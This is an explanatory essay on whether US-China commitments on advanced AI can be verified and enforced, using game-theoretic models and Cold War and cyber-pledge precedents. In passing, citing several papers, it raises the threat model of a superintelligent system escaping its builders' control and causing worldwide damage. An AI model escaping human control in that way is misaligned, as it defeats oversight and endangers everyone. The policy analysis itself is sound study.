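# AI safety commitments between the United States and China: what can be enforced, and what might bind without enforcement

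## What makes a promise between rival states enforceable

The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans should always take part in military decisions that use artificial intelligence. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be ...* noted that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

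The United States and China have begun to make each other promises about advanced AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence". Both leaders agreed to use that term, according to the White House's account in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Such promises were difficult long before AI, because rival states can want the same restraint and still be unable to rely on each other to keep it. In 1961, the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control as cooperation between potential enemies, and most of the ideas that people now apply to AI agreements come from that tradition.

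Governments make the promises, but companies do most of the work the promises cover. In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and Nvidia designs many of the chips they run on. Leaders of all six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026. The best-known Chinese developers include Alibaba and DeepSeek, which have published many of their models as open-weight models, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run or test them. Each country also has a body concerned with testing. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, and its nearest Chinese counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research institutions. An outside tester is an organisation that evaluates a model it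 did not build, and it has early access when the developer gives it access before public release. The companies' role complicates enforcement, because either government can break a promise simply by failing to restrain a private company, and may not know what the company is doing.

### Four properties of a promise

A commitment is a stated promise by a government or company to do or not do something, whether or not the promise is law. A commitment can be binding, clear, verified or enforceable without having the other three properties, although people who discuss AI agreements often use these words as near synonyms.

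Law is the most familiar way to make a promise enforceable, but between great powers it is often the least useful. No court can compel the United States or China to honour a legal obligation on AI. If the two countries ratified a treaty to develop AI "responsibly", it would legally bind them both, but nobody could say what counted as a breach, look for one, or penalise the country responsible.

A commitment is precise if its wording lets two readers with the same facts agree on whether someone has broken it. A precise commitment can still be unenforceable. If a president announced in a speech that no laboratory in his country would use more than a stated number of computing operations to train a model, the promise would be precise, but it would create no legal duty, foreigners could not count the operations, and nothing would happen to the country if it exceeded the limit. The White House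 accord, by contrast, is imprecise. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a commentary by a veteran of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investment for security risks, singles out the accord's wording that the companies "believe" each of them "should" adopt certain controls. A government lawyer would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement, because no conduct could show that a statement containing them was false. By law, CFIUS agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable.

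A precise rule can also fail to achieve its purpose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that inspectors might confirm that a model's training stayed under a computing limit without knowing whether the limit makes anyone safer.

Verification is any process that gives one party evidence about whether another is keeping its commitment. The evidence can come from inspectors or from what diplomats call national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence and need no help from the state under observation. It may also be indirect. Baker and colleagues observe that other parties could treat a refusal to cooperate with a check as a sign of a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement could make the refusal itself a violation. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts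 to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports an agreement in Shenzhen to map out an "action plan" for relations. This promise is easy to verify, because each government will know whether the other turned up to draft the plan, but little else makes it enforceable. Xinhua gave no contents or deadline for the plan and mentioned no penalty if it never appears.

A commitment is enforceable when the other side can detect a breach and impose a penalty that matters. Enforcement therefore always requires some verification, however rough, but it doesn't require a court or even careful drafting. The closest example is probably the trade truce between the two countries, which they extended until January 10, 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Importers learn of a new tariff as soon as customs officers collect it, and the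 other government can respond with its own tariffs.

Third parties may also penalize a state for breaking a promise. Reputational accountability is the pressure to keep a promise because a state known to have broken it would lose trust, partners, customers or standing. Scholars dispute how strongly this pressure binds states. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement after the talks included the Shenzhen pledge on military AI. By these tests, the pledge has no published feature that would make it enforceable.

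### Why a state might break a restraint it wants

Suppose the two countries agree to hold back a dangerous kind of AI development. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) describes the problem each side faces. If American laboratories slow down and Chinese ones do not, Washington may give up a strategic advantage. If Beijing restrains its developers but believes that American laboratories are advancing in secret, it has a strong reason to defect. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard model for this situation. In each cell below, the first number is the payoff to the state choosing the row and the second is its rival's. The numbers are invented, and for now only their order matters.

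| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Race** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each state gets a higher payoff from racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival shows restraint, racing yields 5 and restraint yields 3. If the rival races, racing yields 1 and restraint yields 0. Both states therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both showed restraint. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise of restraint does not change the outcome unless it changes the payoffs.

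Several authors think these payoffs are close to the right ones for AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models each country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses to make its systems safer then loses security with every month the other continues, and both end up doing the minimum on safety. This result depends heavily on the formula, which leaves out accidents that harm both countries. Baker and colleagues give a reason why a country might gain so little from holding back alone. If a carelessly built system could escape control and do damage worldwide, the country accepts a disadvantage and removes little of the danger, since its rival may build the system anyway. They also see this logic in domestic politics, where lawmakers in both countries appear to have retreated from stricter proposals for fear of falling behind.

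Countries are tempted to race mostly because of what the winner might gain. Some writers believe that the first country to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, could dominate the world. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that this possibility alone could set off an intense arms race. But they add that the winner might lose control of what it built, a danger that earlier arms races did not have. A government would rather not win the race if that danger is large enough.

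Suppose that racing alone yields 2 instead of 5, because the racer runs a serious risk of ruining itself along with everyone else. Mutual restraint, at 3, is now the best outcome for both states, and neither gains by cheating if the other keeps its word. But a state that restrains itself while the other races still gets 0. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. It has two stable outcomes (Nash equilibria), mutual restraint and mutual racing, in which neither side can do better by changing course alone. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence has this structure, which it calls a trust dilemma.

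In a stag hunt with these payoffs, a government should restrain itself if it thinks the odds are better than even that its rival will do the same. If the payoff for being left behind is −3 instead of 0, it needs to be more than 80 percent sure. Verification in a stag hunt therefore reassures a government that already wants to comply, and even partial evidence may make it confident enough to do so. In a prisoner's dilemma, the evidence must also lead to a punishment.

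Which game the two countries are in depends on what their leaders believe. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, try to map this. Their model, in a preprint that has not been through peer review, has a frontrunner and a laggard, each of which either pauses or races, and it assumes a 15 percent risk of catastrophe from racing. Four things decide the outcome:

- the gap in capability between the two states
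- the size of the winner's advantage
- how uncertain it is that superintelligence can be built at all
- the cost of losing control, measured against the value of a safe win

When the perceived danger is low and the two states are nearly level, the only stable outcome is a race, as in the prisoner's dilemma. As the perceived danger rises, the game becomes a stag hunt, and when it is very high, both states pause without needing a promise. Under some conditions, the frontrunner pauses out of fear while the laggard sees its chance and races. Roussel and colleagues think that perceptions of the danger are rising, which would move the world towards joint restraint. But much of their evidence consists of open letters and opinion polls, which are weak guides to what Trump or Xi believes.

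A bleaker possibility is that neither government wants restraint, a situation known as Deadlock. Each round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has this structure, giving each player 2 points if both develop unsafely and only 1 if both develop safely. The race becomes a dilemma only because the risk of disaster accumulates. Over the whole game, two safe players expect 59 points each, while two unsafe players each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so mutual safety is better once the risk exceeds about 13 percent. With these same payoffs, a government that puts the risk at 5 percent would prefer that both develop unsafely, while one that puts it at 20 percent would prefer that both develop safely.

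### How much detection a promise needs

The prisoner's dilemma is the hard case, but real rivals play it repeatedly. A breach this year can spoil their dealings in later years, which gives a promise some chance of holding without a court.

Let each period be a year, with the payoffs from the table. A secret breach yields T = 5, mutual restraint yields R = 3 and mutual racing yields P = 1. Let d be the weight that a government gives to next year relative to this one, so that at d = 0.8 a payoff of 1 next year is worth 0.8 today. Leaders have a low d if they are impatient or already doubt that the agreement will last. Let q be the chance that the rival detects a breach in any given year. After detection, both states race in every later year.

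A government that cheats for a year gains T − R = 2. If the rival finds out, the cheat loses R − P = 2 in every later year, and that stream of losses is worth d(R − P)/(1 − d) today. Restraint holds if the loss, multiplied by the chance of detection, is at least as large as the gain. Rearranged, the condition is:

q ≥ (T − R)(1 − d) / (d(R − P))

At d = 0.8 the future loss is 8, so q must be at least 2/8, or 0.25. At d = 0.6 the loss is only 3, so q must be at least 2/3, or about 0.67. The same threshold applies to a government that intends to cheat every year until its rival notices. Below d = 0.5 even certain detection does not deter cheating, because the government gives too little weight to future losses.

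Now add a reputational loss. Suppose that detection also costs the cheat a one-time K = 5 in the following year, as partners withdraw and other negotiations sour. In the denominator, (R − P) becomes (R − P) + K(1 − d):

q ≥ (T − R)(1 − d) / (d[(R − P) + K(1 − d)])

At d = 0.6 the total loss from detection doubles from 3 to 6, and the detection needed falls from 0.67 to 0.33.

| Weight on next year (d) | Detection needed, no reputational loss | Detection needed, reputational loss of 5 |
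|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | restraint cannot hold | 0.60 |

Reputation helps most where governments are impatient, since the loss arrives soon and all at once. But it works only if breaches can be detected. If q is zero, the expected penalty is zero however large K is, and a breach still gains 2. A very low q is nearly as bad. At d = 0.6 and a 10 percent chance of detection, K would have to be about 28 to deter a breach, which is more than nine years of benefits from mutual restraint, and at a 1 percent chance it would have to be about 328.

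Reputation also fails to enforce a promise when the prize for breaking it is large enough. *The Manhattan Trap* doubts that any realistic commitment could change the order of the payoffs once a state's survival is at stake, and the arithmetic supports this. If T rises from 5 to 50, with d = 0.6 and K = 5, a state gains 47 from a breach and loses only 6 even if detection is certain. Reputation is therefore at best a supplement for promises that affect national survival. It is more likely to work for smaller promises, such as sharing test results or reporting an accident, where the gain from cheating is modest.

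### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that monitoring never produces a false finding of cheating. Suppose instead that each year brings a 5 percent chance of a false finding while both sides comply. Since any finding sets off a permanent race, the agreement has only about a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years, even if neither side cheats. It also becomes harder to sustain, because each state gains less by preserving an agreement that may collapse by accident. At d = 0.8, the required probability of detection rises from 0.25 to 0.35. A shorter punishment, such as one year of racing followed by a return to restraint, would limit the damage from mistakes but deter less.

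Monitoring can be imperfect if everyone sees the same evidence. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016), which studies firms that agree to share security information, shows that sufficiently patient firms can sustain almost full cooperation even when a monitor makes mistakes, provided it announces its findings publicly. The United States and China have no such monitor for AI, so they may well disagree about whether a breach occurred. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, and that current measurements of its capabilities are imprecise. Relying on secret intelligence makes the dispute worse, because an agency that learns of a breach from a spy or an intercepted message may be unable to show its evidence without losing the source. Other countries will then have little reason to believe the accusation.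 In the terms of the example, q is positive for the injured government while K stays close to zero.

The threat to respond to a breach by racing permanently must also be credible. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a game-theoretic model of a joint pause in frontier AI, Gan (2026) lets a compliant government that discovers a breach either restart its own programme or keep waiting. With the model's basic payoffs, restarting is worth 1.0 and waiting 0.6, so the threat is credible. Gan also tests the far higher risks of the scenario behind the model, in which an immediate race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. The leading country would then rather wait than race, so its threat is not credible, and no amount of monitoring deters the follower until about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable. So although fear of catastrophe makes joint restraint more attractive,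 it can also remove the threat that deters a rival from cheating.

The worked example assumes that a cheat gains 2 a year and that the two states race on equal terms after detection. Its most serious omission is that, with AI, one successful breach might give a lead that the other side never closes. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests judging an agreement by how much the first defector improves its chance of winning the race. By this measure, early detection helps because the other side can drop its own restraint at once, before the lead has grown, but detection does nothing once the lead is decisive.

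In Gan's model, discovering a secret advance matters only if it happens before the follower catches up with the paused leader. With illustrative payoffs to each country of 2.5 for cooperation, 3.2 for an unanswered breakout and 1.0 for an open race, a 32 percent chance of discovery within that window is enough to deter a breakout, because attempting one is then worth about as much as cooperating (0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 ≈ 2.5). The window shrinks as each side accumulates chips during the pause, in the main example from 12 months at the start to less than six after two years. As it shrinks, more monitoring is needed, and from about month 19 the monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating.

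A lasting lead also raises the question of how the leading state would use it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) studies how a state close to a decisive advantage might signal that it would not use that advantage against its rival's sovereignty, so that the rival does not attack first out of fear. Such promises are especially hard to enforce by the means described above, because they must be kept when the rival has lost most of its power to retaliate.

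A government facing such stakes may not be content with deterrence, because at the 32 percent threshold a rival that cheats anyway still succeeds about two times in three. Under Gan's formula, cutting that to one in ten at the start of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either country in the example would be willing to pay for.

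## Promises with and without verification before AI, 1958 to 2018

In theory, a promise between rivals holds when each side can detect and punish a breach by the other. Governments have made many kinds of these promises since the 1950s, first about nuclear weapons and later about hacking, and historians now know how most of them turned out.

### Nuclear tests and germ weapons

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban, without signing an agreement to stop. The Soviet Union had announced a halt in March, just after finishing a series of tests, but resumed in the autumn because the Western powers had kept testing. President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from October 31, the day the talks opened in Geneva. After two last Soviet tests in early November, all three countries stopped.

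Each side monitored the other with its own seismographs and aircraft that collected radioactive debris. These methods detected explosions in the atmosphere well but often missed small ones underground. That summer, scientists from both blocs had concluded that reliable monitoring would require 160 to 170 control posts on land around the world, but nobody had built them.

The halt lasted almost three years. Khrushchev's government announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume testing, and did so on September 1. By early November the Soviet Union had set off more than 50 devices, including the largest bomb in history, at about 50 megatons.

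Moscow announced this breach, so detecting it did not require seismographs. American intelligence had missed the preparations, which must have taken months, but the promise did not forbid them. The United States resumed testing within two weeks, but only with small underground tests. It had let its readiness for atmospheric tests lapse and did not resume them until April 1962. The limits of the halt were unclear on the American side too. In 1960 and 1961, the Los Alamos laboratory secretly ran dozens of experiments in which nuclear material released less energy than a pound of explosive. US officials decided that these were too small to count as tests, without giving Moscow a chance to disagree.

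In 1963 the three governments banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They still allowed underground tests, largely because they could not agree on the inspections needed to monitor them.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned much more than its parties could observe. It is legally binding and forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it provides for no inspections. A state that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. President Nixon had already ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because his advisers thought germ weapons added little for a country with nuclear ones. The United States therefore gave up little by signing, and it accepted the lack of inspectors.

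The Soviet government expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When American officials demanded an explanation, Moscow blamed contaminated meat, which some American scientists found plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, gave the first detailed inside account after defecting to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

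A laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons, so satellites were of little use. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later defected, recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The lack of inspections hid the Soviet programme from Washington and, if that belief was common in Moscow, also kept Soviet officials from learning that the American one had really ended.

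### Promises that suited both sides

The quickest nuclear reductions of the Cold War came without a treaty. On September 27, 1991, a month after the failed coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev replied on October 5 with similar measures, and Boris Yeltsin extended them in January 1992.

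Neither side could inspect the other's warheads, but each took thousands out of service, probably sooner than negotiators could have agreed on how to count them. Both governments wanted this result. Bush's advisers feared that Soviet warheads would fall into the wrong hands as the country broke up, and Gorbachev had reason to fear the same. Short-range weapons were also losing their purpose as Soviet troops left Eastern Europe.

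It is less clear what happened in the later stages. In 2004 an American official complained that Russia had not finished the reductions it promised, particularly for its ground forces. The Russian foreign ministry replied that the measures had been goodwill gestures and created no obligations. The two governments had never exchanged an agreed count of warheads, so outsiders have no baseline for settling the dispute.

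On October 16, 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, China made its best-known nuclear promise, that it would never be the first to use nuclear weapons under any circumstances. Inspectors cannot verify that intention, but China's forces provided some indirect evidence of it. For decades China kept a small arsenal and, most analysts believe, stored its warheads apart from its missiles, an arrangement poorly suited to a surprise attack.

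The United States has neither relied on China's no-first-use pledge nor matched it. American officials point out that a leader could abandon the pledge in a crisis without warning, and the Pentagon has questioned whether it would survive a conventional attack on China's nuclear forces. The United States also keeps the option of first use partly to reassure its allies. China proposed a no-first-use treaty to the other nuclear powers in 1994, but only Russia made a mutual pledge with it. The indirect evidence for China's pledge has since weakened. By the Pentagon's estimates, China's stockpile grew from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads in 2024, and China has built hundreds of new missile silos.

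China has kept its pledge not to be the first to use nuclear weapons for more than 60 years. This is weak evidence that the pledge restrained it, because no country has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, including those that made no such pledge.

The agreement that Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin announced in Beijing in June 1998 is even harder to assess. They said that their countries would not target strategic nuclear weapons at each other. Neither country could read the coordinates stored in the other's missiles, and whether both kept the promise is unknown. The agreement had almost no military effect, because American crews could have restored the old coordinates within minutes and China probably kept its missiles without warheads in peacetime anyway. It did serve as a friendly signal two years after a crisis over Taiwan.

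### What inspectors added

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, was far more demanding. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, so an inspector who found even one after the deadline had found a breach and did not need to count the rest.

The United States and the Soviet Union first exchanged lists of their missiles and bases. Inspectors then compared the lists with what they found, watched crews destroy the missiles, and returned to the sites at short notice to look for new ones. Each side also stationed inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile plants, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had eliminated 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

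The right to inspect under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty expired in 2001. When the Obama administration accused Russia in July 2014 of having tested a banned cruise missile, it therefore had to rely on intelligence, much of which it would not publish. American officials later identified the missile as the 9M729. Moscow denied the accusation and claimed that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. In January 2019 Russian officers displayed the missile's launch canister, but US officials stayed away, arguing that a static display could not show how far the missile flew. The United States left the treaty that August.

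Inspections might have settled some of this, but they probably would not have saved the treaty, because neither side valued it enough to keep it. The United States was confident for years before it withdrew that Russia had breached the treaty, and NATO governments came to agree, but Russia kept the missile. The treaty had also become less attractive to the United States because China had never joined and had built a large force of the missiles the treaty banned.

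China has generally preferred declarations to inspections. Chinese officials argue that openness is more dangerous for a small nuclear power than for a large one, since a stronger enemy could use the information to find and destroy the smaller power's few weapons. In the talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which ended in 1996, they opposed letting a state use its own intelligence to demand an inspection and wanted approval to require a large number of votes. Under the final text, an inspection needs the support of 30 of the 51 executive council members. China signed the treaty but, like the United States, has not ratified it.

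China has accepted some international inspections. It ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and has since admitted the convention's inspectors to Chinese sites. In 2002 it became the first of the five recognised nuclear powers to bring into force an additional protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which widens the agency's access to civilian nuclear activity. In both cases an international body inspects many countries under common rules, whereas China has never let American inspectors verify limits on its nuclear forces.

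### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

The closest precedent for an AI promise between these two governments concerns commercial hacking. For years American companies had complained that hackers working for the Chinese state stole their designs and business plans. In February 2013 the security firm Mandiant traced many of the thefts to Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by FireEye, the security firm that later bought Mandiant, describes what followed. In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five PLA officers, the first time it had charged foreign government personnel with commercial hacking. In April 2015 President Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on people and companies involved in serious cyberattacks. By the end of August, newspapers were reporting that his administration was preparing to use these sanctions against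 Chinese targets.

Xi Jinping was due in Washington within weeks. On September 16 Obama called the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*. At about the same time, he told business leaders that he was preparing measures that would strain relations if the problem continued.

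On September 25 the two presidents announced an agreement. The White House's *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015) includes the pledge that neither government "will conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) contains the same sentence. Because both governments published the pledge, each could later hold the other to its own words.

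The wording did not cover spying on governments and armed forces, or theft from a company for military purposes. An accuser had to show, in increasing order of difficulty, that hackers took commercial information, that the state directed or knowingly supported them, and that the aim was to help a business.

The two governments set up a ministerial dialogue to supervise the commitments. It would meet twice a year, review how quickly each side answered requests for help with investigations, and have a hotline for disputes. Neither published text provides for inspections or penalties. The White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015) records Obama asking, "are words followed by actions?" and saying that sanctions on individuals and companies remained available to him. Obama also reported Xi's caveat that he could not guarantee the behaviour of all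 1.3 billion people in China.

#### The fall in intrusions

FireEye published its count nine months later. It examined 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or supporting the Chinese state, and identified 262 network intrusions by them since early 2013. Of these, 182 hit organisations in the United States. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gives the figures that drew most attention, more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016. The monthly chart counts active intrusions, so one that lasted several months presumably appears in each of them, which would explain how April 2014 alone could include more than a quarter of the 262.

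FireEye dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, about 15 months before the summit. It also found a further drop just before Xi's visit, and suggests that China may have arranged it to avoid embarrassment. The pledge therefore cannot have started the decline, although it may have helped to prolong it.

The indictment of the PLA officers in May 2014 fits the dates better. FireEye thinks Beijing probably took American penalties more seriously than sceptics in the United States expected. Kevin Mandia of FireEye, quoted by NDTV, listed the threat of sanctions just before the summit among several causes that had "all contributed to a positive result".

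Xi had domestic reasons too. He was centralising control of the armed forces and prosecuting officials who used state resources for their own ends. Officers who hacked for private clients were an obvious target. At the end of 2015 he moved the military's cyber units into a new Strategic Support Force. On this account, China would have cut back on scattered commercial theft even without American pressure, because the leadership wanted disciplined hackers working on its own priorities.

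Another possibility is that the hackers became harder to detect. One group that FireEye followed replaced its tools after a public report exposed them in late 2014, and some of the new ones had features to avoid detection. Another group appears to have stopped attacking American organisations but kept using hacked American servers, and broke into targets in Taiwan, India and Japan. Many analysts later concluded that much of the hacking had moved from the PLA to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, whose hackers were more careful.

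The blog emptywheel objected that FireEye had given no detail on where it saw the decline, and that later discoveries might raise its count. The second objection is fair for the most recent months. Mandiant put the median time between a break-in and its discovery at 146 days in 2015, so a report published in June 2016 would have missed many intrusions from that May. The objection matters less for late 2014 and early 2015, which investigators had had at least a year to examine.

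FireEye had little commercial reason to exaggerate the fall in Chinese hacking, because it sold protection against hackers. IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs* reports that the company cut its 2016 revenue forecast from at least $780 million to no more than $728 million. So the decline in hacking was probably real, though perhaps smaller than the headline numbers.

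#### Whether China kept its word

Hacking continued at a lower level. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. Three of them entered the networks of four firms connected with semiconductors in the spring of 2016, but FireEye saw no data being taken. In another case, hackers who had broken into an American technology company gathered files on navigation software into archives, apparently to steal them. Navigation software is useful to both an aircraft manufacturer and an air force. FireEye says that it often cannot classify such cases without knowing who used the data, and is often unsure how far the Chinese government directs a given group.

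So observers with much the same evidence reached different conclusions. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that China appeared to be abiding by the pledge, citing security executives and government advisers. A senior Obama official quoted by NDTV was not ready to say China was complying fully. A State Department security bulletin, described in the Washington Free Beacon's *State Department Report Says Chinese Cyber Attacks ‘Ongoing’*, warned companies that Chinese espionage against them continued despite the "alleged decrease".

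The next administration formally accused China. In March 2018 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) found that China conducted and supported theft from American companies' networks, and the president cited this finding as grounds for tariffs in a memorandum (Federal Register, 2018). An analyst quoted in CyberScoop's *Trump administration says China broke Obama-Xi hacking agreement* thought this amounted to a ruling that China had violated the accord, though CyberScoop noted that USTR gave no specifics about the incidents. The US government had not yet settled on one position. That July the State Department was still "monitoring" China's compliance and was open to more talks, according to *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage* (Mitchell, 2018).

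In November, USTR's *Update Concerning China's Acts Policies and Practices Related to Technology Transfer* (2018) quoted Attorney General Jeff Sessions, who said that China had obviously not kept its commitment. It also cited security firms that saw Chinese state hacking increase from mid-2017 as dormant groups became active again. Robert Joyce of the National Security Agency also described a resurgence over the previous year, but he attributed it to people based in China and only "sometimes" to the Beijing government.

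Some of the evidence in the update is weaker than it looks. Its most detailed hacking case is an indictment of two Chinese intelligence officers, six hackers and two company insiders for stealing aircraft engine technology. The Justice Department dated the campaign against the engine from 2010 to May 2015, before the pledge. In a second case, an intelligence officer cultivated an employee of an American engine maker and arranged to meet him to gain access to his work computer. That is industrial espionage, but recruiting an employee is not clearly the "cyber-enabled theft" that the two presidents had renounced.

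The case against APT10, a group that hacked companies that manage other firms' computer systems, is stronger. In December 2018 the Justice Department indicted two alleged members of the group for hacking that continued into that year, and said they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. Britain and several other American allies also blamed China, which denied the charges. The overall record makes it likely that Chinese state hackers broke the pledge by 2017 or 2018, though the public evidence of commercial intent is weaker than the accusations implied.

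The United States did penalize China in 2018, but with tariffs that nobody had tied to this promise. USTR imposed them on about $50 billion of Chinese imports in July and August and on about $200 billion more in September. Hacking was one of four complaints behind the tariffs, alongside forced technology transfer, licensing rules and state-directed investment. China could not have escaped them by ending the hacking alone, so they gave it little reason to do so. It retaliated with tariffs of its own. The sanctions threat of 2015 had been narrower, and Xi could reduce that threat by making the promise.

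Xi made another promise at the same news conference, and its history shows that detecting a violation is not enough to make a country keep its word. He said that China did "not intend to pursue militarization" of the islands it was building in the Spratly chain in the South China Sea. Commercial satellites photographed the islands constantly, and by the end of 2016 anyone could see anti-aircraft guns on them. In 2018 American officials said that China had also deployed missiles there. The Pentagon responded by withdrawing China's invitation to a naval exercise. China evidently thought that arming the islands was worth losing the invitation, and it could also argue that the weapons were defensive and that Xi had described only an intention.

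### Agreements to keep talking

Some agreements try only to prevent accidents, without limiting either side's forces. In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships regularly steered toward each other to force the other to turn away, and several collided. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 required crews to keep clear of each other's formations, signal their intentions and refrain from simulated attacks. It did not limit the number of ships, their weapons or where they sailed.

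Checking compliance was easy because crews could see dangerous manoeuvres made against them. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints, largely out of public view, and kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. By the usual estimate, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 by the mid-1970s. Some incidents still occurred, and in 1988 Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, where the two countries disagreed about the right of passage. But neither navy gained much from routine harassment, and each had crews who could suffer if the other resumed it.

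In January 1998, the United States and China signed a looser agreement, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which created regular talks on safety at sea but no rules of conduct. Its first serious test came on April 1, 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days. American diplomats said their Chinese contacts did not answer the telephone for hours.

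The two militaries have since agreed on rules for encounters, in 2014, and added annexes on air-to-air safety and crisis communications, which the White House and Chinese lists from the 2015 summit both record. Beijing still treats the contacts as something it can withdraw. It suspended the maritime talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and did not resume them until April 2024. Chinese officers have long objected that safety rules make American surveillance near their coast less risky and therefore more frequent. An AI incident channel would also be vulnerable to suspension if either government saw silence as a bargaining tool.

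### When unverified promises held

The table compares the cases by how visible a breach was and how much a government stood to gain from one. The estimates of gain are rough, and historians could dispute several of the entries.

| Promise | Could the other side see a breach? | Gain from a breach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No first use, 1964 | Only once it happened | Small in peacetime | No breach |
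| Nuclear test halt, 1958 | Usually, but not the preparations | Large | Lasted almost three years; Moscow ended it openly |
| Biological weapons ban, 1972 | Not reliably | Large, in Moscow's view | Vast secret breach |
| Incidents at sea, 1972 | At once | Small | Both navies mostly complied |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Yes, with inspectors until 2001 | Small at first, larger later | Missiles destroyed; Russia later broke the ban, according to NATO |
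| Tactical nuclear cuts, 1991 | Partly | Small | Large cuts, with a dispute over the remainder |
| Missile targeting, 1998 | No | Almost none | Unknown |
| Commercial hacking, 2015 | Partly, after months | Large | Fewer intrusions at first, then a resurgence |

Promises without inspectors worked best where cheating offered little gain. In 1991 Washington and Moscow both wanted the weapons gone, and at sea both sides wanted to avoid collisions. Where cheating offered more, restraint lasted only while violations were likely to be detected and answered. During the nuclear test halt, each side could expect to notice a large explosion and respond with its own tests. In 2015 private firms could trace many cyber intrusions, and Washington had a specific penalty ready before Xi made his promise. The biological weapons ban had neither a reliable way to detect cheating nor a ready response to it, and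 the Soviet Union violated it for almost two decades.

Eight cases cannot establish this as a rule. They are famous cases, picked because they bear on the argument, and less well-known promises might show a different pattern. They also exclude, by definition, any breach that has stayed secret. If Pasechnik had not defected, the biological weapons ban might have looked like a success for several more years, and any other promise that nobody could check could also have been broken in secret. Even governments that did as they promised may have had other reasons, as the early fall in Chinese hacking suggests.

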